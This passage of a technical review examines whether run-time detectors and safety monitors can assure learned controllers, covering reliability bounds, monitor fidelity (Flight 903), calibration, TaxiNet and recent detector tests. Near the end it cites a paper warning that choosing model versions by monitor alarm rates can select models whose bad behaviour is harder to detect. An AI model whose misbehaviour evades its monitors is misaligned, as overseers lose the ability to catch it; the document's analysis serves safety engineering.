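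If engineers instead accept any program that fails on no more than one demand in a million, the worst-case probability that the program is unacceptable falls from 2.5 per cent after 100,000 tests without a failure to about one in 800,000 after ten million. A program that fails more often than once in a million demands would almost certainly fail at least once in ten million tests. But few teams can run that many realistic tests, and Zhao and colleagues describe the improvement from an achievable number of tests as modest.

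Engineers who apply this idea to an envelope detector need to define ε as the share of exits it misses, because a limit on the share of all readings it gets wrong would be much weaker. The balancing machine takes 180,000 readings an hour, so if the rod leaves the box once in 1,000 hours, there is one exit for every 180 million readings. A detector that is wrong on only one reading in a million could miss every exit. A detector that misses 5 per cent of exits is far from quasi-perfect, so the extension helps with very rare faults but not with the ordinary errors of a learned detector.

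### What one successful alarm would prove

Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, examines what happens when assessors use Littlewood and Rushby's assumptions to learn from tests. He also considers pairs in which either component can put a plant in a safe state. Most of the trouble comes from assuming that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

Suppose A fails in a test and B works. Under the assumption, an imperfect B would have failed too, so B must be perfect. Popov proves that one such test raises the probability that B is perfect to 1, whatever it was before. In his numerical example, the assessor begins with a 50 per cent probability that B is perfect. After 5,000 tests in which A fails once and B never does, the assessor has to conclude that the whole system is certain never to fail, which Popov rightly calls implausible.

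The same reasoning would give an equally absurd result for an envelope detector. If someone bumped the bench, the rod left the box and the detector raised an alarm, the assessor would conclude that the detector is complete. A more realistic assumption is that an incomplete detector would miss 5 per cent of exits. If the assessor starts with a 50 per cent probability that the detector is complete, one correct alarm then raises this only to about 51 per cent, and reaching 99 per cent would take 90 correct alarms in a row.

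A single failure of B has the opposite effect, because it reduces the probability that B is perfect to zero and leaves the pair only as reliable as A alone. Popov also shows that tests without any failures can link beliefs about the two components, so that the probability that B is perfect depends on A's failure probability even if it did not before the tests.

Despite this criticism, pA × pB is still an upper limit when an assessor has good values for both. Popov also confirms that the cautious assumptions remain cautious after a run of tests in which nothing fails. The problem arises when an assessor treats a worst case as a fact. Assuming that an imperfect B always fails alongside A raises the estimated risk, which is safe, but once A has failed and B has worked, the same assumption makes the estimate far too low. An assessor can avoid this by working out PB1 from a realistic model of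 how imperfect detectors behave before putting it into the bound. That requires knowledge of imperfect detectors that the original method did not need. Popov does not think the difficulties are unavoidable, but he leaves finding a better method to future research.

### A monitor that worked as specified

On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays temporarily went blank. Littlewood and Rushby trace the blank displays to a monitor meant to detect faults in one of the aircraft's data buses.

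The monitor could not observe such a fault directly, so it checked whether the data were physically plausible. Its designers had decided that an aircraft would not roll faster than 40 degrees per second, and that any higher reading must come from a faulty bus. But the stalling aircraft was rolling faster than that. The monitor raised an alarm, the bus reset automatically, and the reset blanked the displays.

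The monitor worked as specified, so proving that its code met the specification would not have prevented the incident. The problem was that an implausible roll rate was a poor sign of a faulty bus. Littlewood and Rushby use the term "fidelity" for how well a monitored property matches the event it should indicate.

They considered extending the probability of imperfection to cover fidelity, but concluded that this would be a mistake. Whether a program contains a dangerous fault is the same on every occasion, but fidelity varies. In level flight, a roll rate above 40 degrees per second may be a good indicator of a fault, but in a stall it may be a very poor one. Fidelity is therefore a matter of reliability, and engineers have to measure how often the property gives the right answer.

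This brings back the dependence that the bound was designed to avoid. On Flight 903, the stalls caused the monitor's error and also made the instruments unusually important. An average over ordinary flights would not have shown that connection.

Poor fidelity can also make a monitor miss dangerous events. In the example with a limit of 0.0000011 per hour, suppose that 2 per cent of A's failures do not trigger the monitored property. Even a perfect monitor would miss these failures, which add about 0.000002 per hour and raise the limit to about 0.0000031. Imperfect fidelity then accounts for about two thirds of the limit, and further work on the monitor's code would hardly change that limit.

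An envelope detector on a box is a perfect test of whether a reading lies outside the box, but it may be a much poorer test of whether the machine has left the conditions in which the proof holds, as with the 300-gram rod described earlier.

False alarms need a separate calculation, because the monitor alone raises them. Littlewood and Rushby bound their rate by M2, which again covers shared parts, plus the probability that the monitor has a fault that could cause false alarms, multiplied by the rate at which it would raise them if it did. If a false alarm is dangerous, they suggest that the probability of such a fault may need to be as low as one in a million. Tests showing that even a faulty monitor would rarely raise a false alarm could relax this to about one in 1,000. On the A340, a false alarm would probably only have led the pilots to work through standard checks, so a modest claim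 would be enough. For Flight 903, they conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution and suggest alternatives such as a fault-tolerant bus or checksums that reveal corrupted data.

### Guards that need machine learning to see

The argument from simplicity works best when a sensor directly measures the quantity that matters. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (revised 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby object that this is often not the case. They argue that for many machines that act in the physical world, it is hard to build a "guard" (a simpler component that protects against an AI system's errors) that can perceive its surroundings without machine learning.

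The distance check in the car-following monitor described earlier takes a few lines of code, which engineers can prove correct. But the check needs the position of the car in front, and if a network extracts this from camera images, the monitor is no longer simple. An assessor who counts the network as part of the monitor has to set PB1 close to 1, because the network will sometimes be wrong. If the main controller uses the same network, the network's errors belong in M1, and improving the distance check won't reduce them.

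Bloomfield and Rushby propose several layers of defence, in which simpler systems guard more complex ones and engineers assure some of the simplest by conventional methods. Where a guard has to rely on learned perception, they look for ways to trust it less, such as using diverse components and dividing the operating conditions into small, narrowly defined sets.

Layering learned guards can reduce risk considerably, but engineers cannot assume that the combined error rate is the product of the individual rates, just as they cannot for two complicated programs. If two guards each miss 5 per cent of dangerous events, the share that gets past both is 0.25 per cent if their errors are independent and 5 per cent if they miss the same events. In fog, a guard that uses radar is less likely to fail at the same time as a camera than a second camera is. To find out how much less likely, engineers have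 to test both guards on the same dangerous events.

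## Does making the detector more conservative settle the matter?

Engineers could set the balancing machine's detector to accept only angles between −0.4 and 0.4 radians, although the certificate covers angles up to 0.5. The detector does not have to find the exact edge of the certified region R, because a detector is complete as long as everything it accepts is in R, however many alarms it raises inside R.

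This makes completeness easier to defend. With the limit at 0.4, a sensor error of 0.01 radians no longer causes a missed exit. Neither does rounding to two decimal places, or a programmer who types 0.45 by mistake. The engineers only have to show that such errors add up to less than 0.1 radians, and they don't need the exact size of any of them. (A wider margin does not help with a faulty comparison that accepts "not a number".)

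In the extreme case, a detector raises an alarm on every reading. It is complete, since it cannot miss an exit, but useless, since the brake clamps the rod permanently. Ruchkin and colleagues describe a milder case. If engineers could verify a machine only for sensors with no noise, a monitor on the real machine would almost always reject the model used in the proof.

Engineers who make the detector more cautious therefore also have to work out how much of the time the machine can do its job and how safe the fallback is.

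### What a wider margin costs

In the earlier invented example, the rod leaves the box once in 1,000 hours and the fallback does harm on one alarm in 100. Suppose also that alarms become ten times as frequent each time the engineers lower the angle limit by 0.1 radians. A complete detector then gives these results:

| Angle limit (radians) | Alarms | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Once in 1,000 hours | Once in 100,000 hours |
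| 0.4 | Once in 100 hours | Once in 10,000 hours |
| 0.3 | Once in 10 hours | Once in 1,000 hours |
| 0.2 | Once an hour | Once in 100 hours |

Without a detector, harm occurs once in 1,000 hours. A limit of 0.4 makes harm ten times less frequent. A limit of 0.3 gives no benefit, because false alarms reach their break-even rate. A limit of 0.2 makes harm ten times more frequent than with no detector, even though the detector never misses an exit.

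If the fallback never did harm, a wider margin would only reduce the time the network is in use. The hybrid ACAS Xu design comes close to this case. If its check module raised an alarm on every input, the design would lose only the memory savings that the network was meant to provide. On Flight 903, by contrast, the response to a false alarm blanked the pilots' displays.

### Combining confidence in several assumptions

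Some verification assumptions concern things that no instrument measures directly, such as whether a vehicle still moves as its model predicts. Engineers then have no simple limit to tighten. Ruchkin and colleagues propose a method called confidence composition for these cases:

1. Verify the machine under explicit assumptions, and write a logical formula over them that guarantees safety when it is true. With two redundant sensors, the formula might be "sensor 1 works or sensor 2 works".
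2. For each assumption, build a monitor that estimates the probability that the assumption holds, given the observations so far.
3. Combine the estimates into one number for the whole formula.

A monitor is calibrated if its estimates match how often the assumption holds. When it gives 0.8, for example, the assumption should hold 80 per cent of the time. Monitors often don't start out calibrated, so the method adjusts them using recorded data in which engineers know whether the assumption held.

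Overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates, so Ruchkin and colleagues introduce a measure that looks for the worst overestimate. For a monitor M of an assumption A, the conservative calibration error is the largest value, over all estimates p, of

p − Pr(A holds, given that M = p).

Suppose a monitor gives only two estimates. When it gives 0.9, the assumption holds 70 per cent of the time, and when it gives 0.4, the assumption holds 60 per cent of the time. The conservative calibration error is 0.2, the overestimate in the first case. A monitor is conservative if this error is zero or less, meaning that the monitor never overestimates.

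In both of the paper's experiments, two assumptions must hold at the same time. One way to combine the monitors' estimates is to multiply them, so that 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.54. Another is to take a weighted average, with more weight on the monitor whose estimates vary less. An average can be far too high. If estimates of 1.0 and 0.2 are accurate, the chance that both assumptions hold is at most 0.2, but the equally weighted average is 0.6.

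Ruchkin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the product's conservative calibration error, but the bound is 0.25 even when both monitors are perfectly calibrated. It is looser than it needs to be, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the product of two perfectly calibrated monitors never overestimates under the paper's own conditions. In practice, overestimates come from poor calibration and from conditions that do not hold.

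One of those conditions is that the assumptions are independent of each other once the combined estimate is known. Ruchkin and colleagues write that assuming this is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of failure. The effect of a shared cause depends on whether safety needs all the assumptions to hold or only one. Suppose each of two assumptions holds 90 per cent of the time, and a single fault always breaks both. If safety needs both, assuming independence gives an estimate of 81 per cent, which is cautious because the true figure is 90. If only one is needed, as with redundant sensors, the estimate rises to 99 per cent, which is too high because the true figure is still 90.

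### From the assumptions to safety

The combined number estimates whether the assumptions hold, but engineers want to know whether the machine will be safe. Two end-to-end theorems connect the assumptions to the machine's safety.

The theorem about average error requires a safety-relevant model, meaning that the real machine is rarely safe when it behaves in a way the model does not cover. The probability that it is safe in those cases is at most e₁. The assumptions must be safety-relevant too, so the modelled machine is safe with probability at most e₂ when it violates them. If the combined monitor's average calibration error for the assumptions is at most e₃, its average error as an estimate of safety is at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃.

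The theorem about conservatism requires weaker conditions. If the assumptions are sufficient for the safety proof, the combined monitor's worst overestimate of safety is no larger than its worst overestimate of the assumptions. This is because the proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold, and the machine may still be safe when they fail, which can only make the estimate more cautious.

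Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car and a simulated underwater vehicle. The car has a weak engine and has to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps, so it must first roll back up the opposite slope to gain speed. Its proof assumes suitable starting conditions and the gentler of two possible slopes. The underwater vehicle has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. Its proof assumes a suitable position and heading, and motion that matches the model. In about a third of its runs, a stuck fin limits how sharply the vehicle can turn.

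When the assumptions failed, the car was still safe 18 per cent of the time and the underwater vehicle 6 per cent, so a failed assumption was a good sign of danger in these tests.

Combining the monitors also helped. Given one safe and one unsafe case chosen at random, the product gives the safe case the higher estimate about 78 per cent of the time for the car and 82 per cent for the underwater vehicle, compared with 70 and 80 per cent for the better single monitor.

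The table shows how the combined safety estimates changed when the team penalised overconfidence more heavily during calibration. Logistic regression is a third way of combining the monitors, fitted to recorded data from both together. A negative worst overestimate means the estimates were too low at every confidence level.

| Combination and calibration | Car: worst overestimate | Car: average error | Underwater vehicle: worst overestimate | Underwater vehicle: average error |
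|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, neutral | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Product, cautious | 0.18 | 0.22 | −0.08 | 0.31 |
| Weighted average, neutral | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Weighted average, cautious | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Logistic regression, neutral | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Logistic regression, cautious | −0.24 | 0.28 | −0.05 | 0.26 |

For the underwater vehicle, cautious calibration removed the product's overestimates but nearly tripled its average error. For the car, it hardly changed the worst overestimate. One of the car's monitors became more cautious on average but less cautious when its estimate was 0.9 or higher, the range in which a designer would probably let the network keep control.

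Even a conservative estimate is much weaker than completeness. If the fallback takes over whenever the estimate drops below 0.9, as many as one in ten of the accepted cases could be unsafe. The underwater vehicle made only 194 runs, far too few to support a threshold such as 0.999. Ruchkin and colleagues themselves suggest using these monitors as an early warning and not as the final check on safety.

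### Which conditions nobody checks at run time

Engineers can prove before deployment that the assumptions are sufficient. The other conditions depend on how the machine behaves in operation. The limit on average error requires that the real machine is rarely safe outside the model, and both theorems require the combined monitor to stay calibrated. Ruchkin and colleagues add the independence conditions to derive that calibration from the individual monitors. Their limit on the product's average error also requires that knowing the combined estimate does not make the individual estimates more variable. They say this is difficult to prove, although it held in all their experiments.

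The vehicle cannot check its monitors' calibration while it runs, because it cannot directly observe whether the assumptions hold. Engineers can measure calibration on earlier runs, but they must assume that future runs will be similar. For example, a monitor calibrated on vehicles with stuck fins may be badly calibrated for a vehicle in a strong current.

### The most permissive monitor for a taxiing aircraft

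Another approach is to calculate the largest safe set of behaviour and accept all of it. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. The network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle of its heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of straight ahead.

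Nobody can write down which images the network reads correctly, so the analysis leaves the network out. It looks for the weakest assumption about the network's estimates, which is the condition that allows every sequence of estimates that keeps the aircraft safe and forbids the rest:

1. Divide the taxiway into left, middle and right strips, and the headings into left, straight and right.
2. Model how the controller responds to each estimate (go straight, turn left or turn right) and how each command moves the aircraft.
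3. Let the estimates take any value, however wrong, and find the sequences that lead to an unsafe position or heading.
4. Hide the aircraft's true position, since a monitor on board may have no access to it. If a sequence of estimates could lead to an error, count it as unsafe.
5. Remove the unsafe sequences. Those that remain make up the assumption.

A run-time monitor tracks the network's estimates and aborts the trip when they no longer match any allowed sequence. Suppose the aircraft starts in the middle strip, heading straight, and the network wrongly reports that it is heading left. The controller turns right, which takes the aircraft into the right strip, heading right. Only a left turn can now keep it safe, so the monitor accepts the three estimates that produce a left turn and aborts on the other six. One of the three, "middle strip, heading right", is wrong but harmless because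 it still produces the left turn.

The monitor needs only seven states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft. With 101 strips it needs 301 states, and the calculation takes about 82 seconds. If the estimates alone are not enough to keep the aircraft safe, Step 4 can end with no allowed sequences, in which case the monitor would reject everything.

In this model, the monitor can work out the aircraft's position from its starting point and the commands since then, so it relies on the model of the aircraft's motion rather than on the accuracy of any estimate. If a crosswind pushed the aircraft into another strip, the monitor could accept a dangerous estimate. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* makes the similar point that the validity of monitors in general depends on the representations that turn physical states into something they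 can observe.

To find out how often the monitor would intervene, Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's error rates on 11,108 images and added them to the model. The probability of a violation approaches 1 as the trip gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The error rates in the paper's appendix imply that the monitor would abort about 8 per cent of trips by the second estimate and about half by the tenth.

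Within the model, none of these is a false alarm, because each blocked command would have immediately taken the aircraft off the taxiway or turned it too far. A real aircraft might often have recovered, since in the model a single turn is enough to move it into the next strip, and the middle strip is over 5 metres wide. A finer model might therefore allow more commands. But on these figures, the aircraft could not taxi for long even with the most permissive safe monitor, so the network itself needs to be better.

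### Where the margin comes from

A detector can also reject many inputs and still miss errors. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), the TaxiNet system has a guard that uses rules extracted from the network's internal activations to reject images on which the network is likely to be wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. The guard rejects 1,983 of the 11,108 images (18 per cent), including 840 for which the network had the heading category right. The network gets the heading category wrong for 2,190 of the images that the guard accepts.

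The guard raises the share of correct heading categories from 70 to 76 per cent. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The analysis treats each picture as an independent draw, which makes the chance of ten rejections in a row about one in 30 million. But if fog or glare caused the first rejection, the next nine pictures would probably be rejected too. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the images are representative and that conditions do not change over time, and they leave relaxing these assumptions to future work.

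A margin can depend on data even when a formula defines the region. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) studies the part of Autoware, an open-source driving system, that steers a car along a planned path. Ishii proves that a simplified car stays close to the path if its steering and speed meet certain constraints, which include a margin ε for position. When the car is driving straight, for example, its next target point must be less than ε to either side of its line of travel.

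Ishii then checked recordings of simulated drives against the constraints and found that the car reached its targets to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 metres per second. The proof holds for the simplified car regardless of the simulation results, but Ishii confirms only by experiment that the simplified model covers everything the real Autoware controller does.

Deliberate interference is harder to allow for. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on learned control of mobile phone networks, argues that existing guarantees for designs that switch to a fallback assume the monitor's measurement error is either zero or random. An attacker's changes are neither zero nor random. If someone tampers with the balancing machine's angle sensor so that it reads 0.2 radians too low, a rod at 0.55 reads as 0.35 and passes even with the limit at 0.4.

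Conservatism is a good answer to the regress argument when engineers can define the region in measured quantities, show that the errors are well within the margin, and provide a fallback that is safe and undisruptive enough to use often. The balancing machine meets these conditions if its brake is gentle and nobody tampers with the sensor. The engineers still rely on a figure for the sensor's accuracy, but it can be off by several times without the detector missing an exit from the region.

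The answer is much weaker when the margin comes from data. The safety case then needs a claim that operating conditions will resemble those in which engineers measured the errors, which is close to the assumption the detector was meant to remove. Engineers can widen the margin, which causes more alarms, but they cannot determine from the same data how wide it has to be for conditions they have not sampled.

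## Can a detector be tested independently of the network it guards?

Engineers who cannot prove that a detector is complete can still test it. They could switch the network off, feed the detector thousands of inputs from outside the certified region and count how many it misses. Testing the detector alone is attractive because developers may retrain a network often while the detector stays the same.

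Arguments for testing the detector separately often combine the claim that engineers can measure its miss rate without running the network with the claim that its misses are unrelated to the network's errors. The first claim can be true when the second is false, since a detector with a well-measured miss rate may still fail in the same fog as the network.

### How many exits a test needs

Suppose a detector misses a share m of exits, and engineers test it on n exits that are independent of each other and representative of those in operation. The detector catches all of them with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95 per cent upper limit on the miss rate, which is approximately

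m ≤ 3/n.

A limit of 0.001 therefore requires about 3,000 exits without a miss. One miss during the test raises the required number to about 4,700, and two misses raise it to about 6,300.

In the earlier invented example, the balancing machine's rod leaves the box once every 1,000 hours. Waiting for 3,000 exits would take 3 million hours, or about 340 years. If the detector caught them all, the engineers could claim that it misses at most one exit per million hours. But 3 million hours without a missed exit would support that claim directly, without a separate figure for the detector.

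The two tests take equally long whatever the exit rate e is. In T hours there are about eT exits, so the limit on m is 3/(eT). Multiplying this by e gives a limit of 3/T missed exits per hour, which doesn't depend on e.

Engineers save time only if they cause exits artificially. Someone who bumps the bench once a minute produces 3,000 exits in 50 hours. They still need to measure how often exits occur in normal use, but that takes far less observation. If they see ten exits in 10,000 hours, the 95 per cent upper limit on the exit rate is about 1.7 per 1,000 hours. Combined with the bench test, this supports a limit of about 1.7 missed exits per million hours, with at least 90 per cent confidence. Testing that limit directly would take more than a million hours.

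This assumes that the bumps resemble future exits. Suppose one real exit in ten comes from a vibration that also disturbs the angle sensor, and the detector misses half of those. Its true miss rate is then 5 per cent, 50 times the calculated limit, even though it passed all 3,000 tests. Testing with more of the same bumps would lower the calculated limit without revealing the problem.

The exits also have to be independent. A bump that keeps the rod outside the box for a second produces 50 readings but only one exit, so counting readings would make the test look much stronger than it is.

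Engineers can make provoked exits more realistic by varying them. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing a monitor against every threat that a safety analysis identifies, because the monitor may detect errors better under some threats than others. These tests cover only the kinds of exit that somebody has anticipated.

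### What recent tests measured

In recent tests, learned detectors had miss rates far above 0.001 or raised so many false alarms that a machine could hardly operate. A miss is a network error or an unfamiliar object that raises no alarm. None of the tests below uses a certified region.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor for a network that locates road users in laser scans. The monitor uses summaries of the network's activations over four successive frames. The test set has 6,019 frames from 150 recorded drives, and in 918 of those frames the network misses at least one road user in a corridor ahead of the car.

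In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They combine three monitors. One checks the aircraft's position and attitude, another checks four image statistics (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges), and the third checks the network's internal features.

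*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares 22 OOD detectors on 3.1 million images from an industrial sorting machine. The machine photographs small falling objects, such as nuts and grains, against a constant background, so conditions are much more controlled than on a road.

*Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) presents a method for finding anomalies in vehicle sensor data. According to the paper, checking false alarms costs money, so a fleet operator can handle only a limited number.

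| Test | Missed (per cent) | False alarms (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Road users in laser scans | 5 | 76 |
| Road users in laser scans, stricter limit on misses | 1 | Over 90 |
| Vehicle sensor data | 5 | 53 |
| Runway images, all three monitors | 52 | 39 |
| Sorting machine, best of 22 detectors | 14 | 5 |
| Sorting machine, stricter limit on false alarms | 23 | 1 |

The false-alarm figures are shares of the inputs that needed no alarm.

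The laser-scan monitor cuts the share of accepted frames with a missed road user from 15 per cent to under 4 per cent when it is set to let through 5 per cent of such frames. But at that setting it rejects 79 per cent of all frames. Yatbaz and colleagues present it as a low-cost supervisory signal, not as something that could assure safety alone.

The runway monitors help much less. Together they reject 41 per cent of the images, but the network's error rate on the rest falls only from 20 to 18 per cent. They catch 48 per cent of the errors, compared with the 41 per cent that rejecting the same number of images at random would catch. Dario and colleagues conclude that their system would be unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

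Even the 1 per cent false-alarm rate on the sorting machine would be too high for many machines. At that rate, the balancing machine, which takes 180,000 readings an hour, would have 1,800 false alarms an hour. In the earlier example, about one every 11 hours was enough to cancel the detector's benefit. Successive readings are similar, so many of these alarms would merge, but even one separate false alarm an hour would be too many.

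### How much the result depends on the test set

The sorting-machine figures are averages over four kinds of outside image. For the best detector, with false alarms at 1 per cent, the miss rates differ enormously:

| Outside images | Missed (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Photographs from public collections | 0.0 |
| Simulated faults, such as camera failures | 2.4 |
| Non-food objects, such as glass and stones | 37 |
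| Other foods | 55 |

An engineer who tested the detector only on the public photographs would report that it is almost perfect. If it caught all of the roughly 100,000 photographs, the formula above would give an upper limit of about 3 misses in 100,000. That limit would not apply to glass in the food. When the task is to sort almonds, the same detector accepts 58 per cent of cigarette butts and 91 per cent of wood pellets, even at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

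Another problem arises when engineers use provoked exits both to tune a detector and to test it. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) examines detectors fitted partly on examples of outside images. Developers usually fit such a detector on half of an outside collection and test it on the other half. Lee and Kang also fitted detectors on several collections and tested them on a different one, which they had kept out of the fitting entirely.

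One detector was tested on a network trained to recognise 100 kinds of object in small photographs. Given one normal and one outside image, it ranked them correctly 94.5 per cent of the time in the usual test, but 74.7 per cent when the outside images came from an entirely new collection. A simple score that used no outside images was right 80.8 per cent of the time. The fitted detector did worse than this on a new collection because it had mostly learned to recognise a particular one. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation collection did not inflate the results in this way.

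For the balancing machine, this means a detector tuned on one person's bumps should be tested on exits of a different kind, not only on bumps held back from the same set.

A good result in one setting is also weak evidence about another. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tests seven detectors on 17 image collections, with false alarms at 5 per cent. Every detector misses at least 89 per cent of outside images in its worst case. On photographs of birds, a detector that measures how far the best-matching label stands out from the others misses 23 per cent, while one that measures how strong the best match is misses 2 per cent. The order reverses on ImageNet, a large general collection.

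The proportion of abnormal inputs also affects how many of a detector's alarms are correct. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) examines four collections of surveillance video in which between 6 and 82 per cent of test frames show something abnormal. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of abnormal frames and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of normal ones. In the collection with the highest proportion of abnormal frames, 99 per cent of its alarms would be correct, compared with only 54 per cent in the collection with the lowest. The paper gives these differences as one reason why a threshold set on one collection transfers poorly to another.

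Artificial changes may also be easier to handle than natural ones. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten methods for predicting how well networks will perform in new conditions. Many work well when researchers create those conditions by corrupting images, such as with noise or blur. Fewer than half work well when the difference comes from how the images were collected. These methods are not detectors, but engineers who provoke exits by adding noise to images should expect a similar gap.

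### When a safer controller made the vehicle less safe

The network can change which exits occur, so a detector's miss rate may change even if the detector stays the same. The clearest evidence is a driving simulation in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022).

A network drives a simulated car through a town, and a separate monitor brakes hard if a collision is about to happen. The monitor uses no machine learning. It measures the distance and relative speed of obstacles with a laser scanner, which the network does not use. The team saved the network at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios with four levels of traffic:

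1. The network drives without the monitor until it crashes or reaches its destination.
2. If it crashes, the simulator replays exactly the same trip with the monitor.
3. The monitor may brake only in the last two seconds before the crash.
4. The share of crashes that the monitor prevents is its coverage.

These are the results with twice the normal number of vehicles on the road:

| Network version | Crashes per 100 km without the monitor | Coverage (per cent) | Crashes per 100 km with the monitor |
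|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 96 | 71 | 28 |
| C2 | 69 | 75 | 17 |
| C3 | 76 | 71 | 22 |
| C4 | 79 | 73 | 21 |
| C5 | 51 | 60 | 20 |

Without the monitor, C5 crashed 26 per cent less often than C2, but with the monitor it crashed 18 per cent more often. The vehicle with C5 was also 4 to 14 per cent less safe than the one with C2 at the other three levels of traffic.

A fall in coverage does not by itself make a vehicle less safe. Per 100 kilometres, the monitor prevented 52 of C2's 69 crashes and left 17. If further training had removed only crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, coverage would have fallen, but 17 crashes would still have remained. With C5, 20 remained, so C5 must also have caused more crashes of the kinds that the monitor could not prevent. The monitor would have needed a coverage of at least 66 per cent with C5 to leave no more crashes than it did with C2.

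An engineer who tested the parts separately would have underestimated the crash rate. Combining the coverage measured with C2 and the crash rate of C5 gives about 11 crashes per 100 kilometres, averaged over the four traffic levels, whereas the simulation gave about 17. Terrosi and colleagues call estimating the two figures separately "illusory", and argue that engineers need to assess the network and monitor together after every change to the network.

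The experiment has important limits. Even C5 alone crashed about every two or three kilometres, so it was far less safe than a car that a manufacturer would sell. The monitor could not cause accidents in the experiment, but sudden braking on a real road can. Each version made 600 trips at each level of traffic, so the difference between 17 and 20 crashes rests on at most about 150 unprevented crashes for C2 and 240 for C5. Chance could explain part of that difference. No replication seems to have been published. Terrosi and colleagues claim only that such reversals can happen, not that they are common.

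That is still enough to undermine a safety case that assumes they cannot happen. The monitor in this experiment had its own sensor and no learned parts, so its design was about as separate from the network's as engineers could reasonably want. Its coverage still depended on the network, because the network determined which dangerous situations the monitor had to handle.

The same applies to an envelope detector with a measured miss rate, because that rate is an average over different kinds of exit, and a retrained network may produce a different mixture. A detector that provably catches every exit does not have this problem. If engineers retrain the balancing machine's network, it needs a new certificate, but the four comparisons still detect every reading outside the box. If they had only tested their detector, they would need to repeat the tests with the kinds of exit the new network produces.

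### Detectors that use the network's own features

Many detectors are much less separate from the network than the monitor in the driving simulation. The learned monitor in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) takes the same inputs as the component it guards, so a dirty lens could affect both. Other detectors use the network's activations.

In the balancing machine's network, both hidden units depend only on 2 × angle + velocity. This sum is 0.8 at an angle of 0.2 radians and a velocity of 0.4, and also at an angle of 1.0 radians and a velocity of −1.2. The rod leans by 11 degrees in the first state and 57 in the second, but the activations are identical, so a detector that uses only those activations must accept both states or flag both.

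The network's command is also the same, −2.4 newton-metres, so the torque limit holds in both cases. But if the certified property is that the rod stays upright, a detector that accepts the state at 11 degrees will always miss the exit at 57 degrees.

Larger networks may discard useful information in the same way. Yatbaz and colleagues gave their monitor activations from an early, a middle and a late part of their network. The late activations were the least useful, and adding them to the other two sets made the results worse.

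The runway study gives some evidence of how features can fail together with the network. Dario and colleagues corrupted their test images with noise, blur, fog and changes in brightness. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82 per cent of images. The monitor that used its features caught only 6 per cent of those errors, yet rejected 46 per cent of the images that the network handled correctly. One possible reason is that the monitor checks the features of each runway the network detects, so it has nothing to check when noise stops the network from detecting any.

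The monitor that used image statistics caught all the errors on these noisy images, but only because it rejected every image. On ordinary images, each monitor caught about 20 per cent of the errors, but the one that used image statistics rejected 19 per cent of the correctly handled images, compared with 8 per cent for the one that used network features.

Using both monitors can help because they respond to different things. With a medium level of frosted blur, each monitor missed about 84 per cent of the network's errors, and the two together missed 71 per cent. That is almost exactly the share expected if their misses were independent, though this may not hold for other kinds of corruption.

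A detector that uses a network's features also changes when engineers retrain or replace the network. De la Jara and colleagues found that replacing only the underlying model changed which detector was best in 7 of 13 comparisons. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) cites an experiment in which training that packed each class's features more tightly made outside inputs easier to detect but made the network worse at handling them. Engineers who train a network to handle outside inputs better may therefore weaken a detector that uses its features.

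A detector trained on the same data as the network can share its blind spots, even if the detector has its own features. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images for the runway task, found that only 64 per cent met their stated landing conditions, and removed the rest before training. A detector fitted to all the images would have learned to accept conditions in which nobody intended the system to operate.

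Some researchers think the benefits of using a network's internals outweigh the loss of independence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that monitoring should ideally be uncorrelated with the techniques used in training, since the monitor is meant to catch failures that training did not remove. It warns that developers who choose between versions of a model by how often the monitor raises an alarm may accidentally select one whose bad behaviour is harder to detect. But it predicts that this effect will be minor in practice and recommends that monitors use every helpful source of information, including the model's internals.

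The results on ordinary runway images support using the network's internals, but those on noisy images show how badly that can fail. Selection could also cause trouble in simpler machines. If engineers keep retraining the balancing machine's network until a learned detector stops raising alarms, the final network may rarely leave the certified region, or the detector may miss its exits. The alarm count is the same in both cases, so the engineers need another way to track the rod, such as a separate angle sensor that isn't used in training or in choosing between versions.

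## What must a safety case still defend once a detector is in place?

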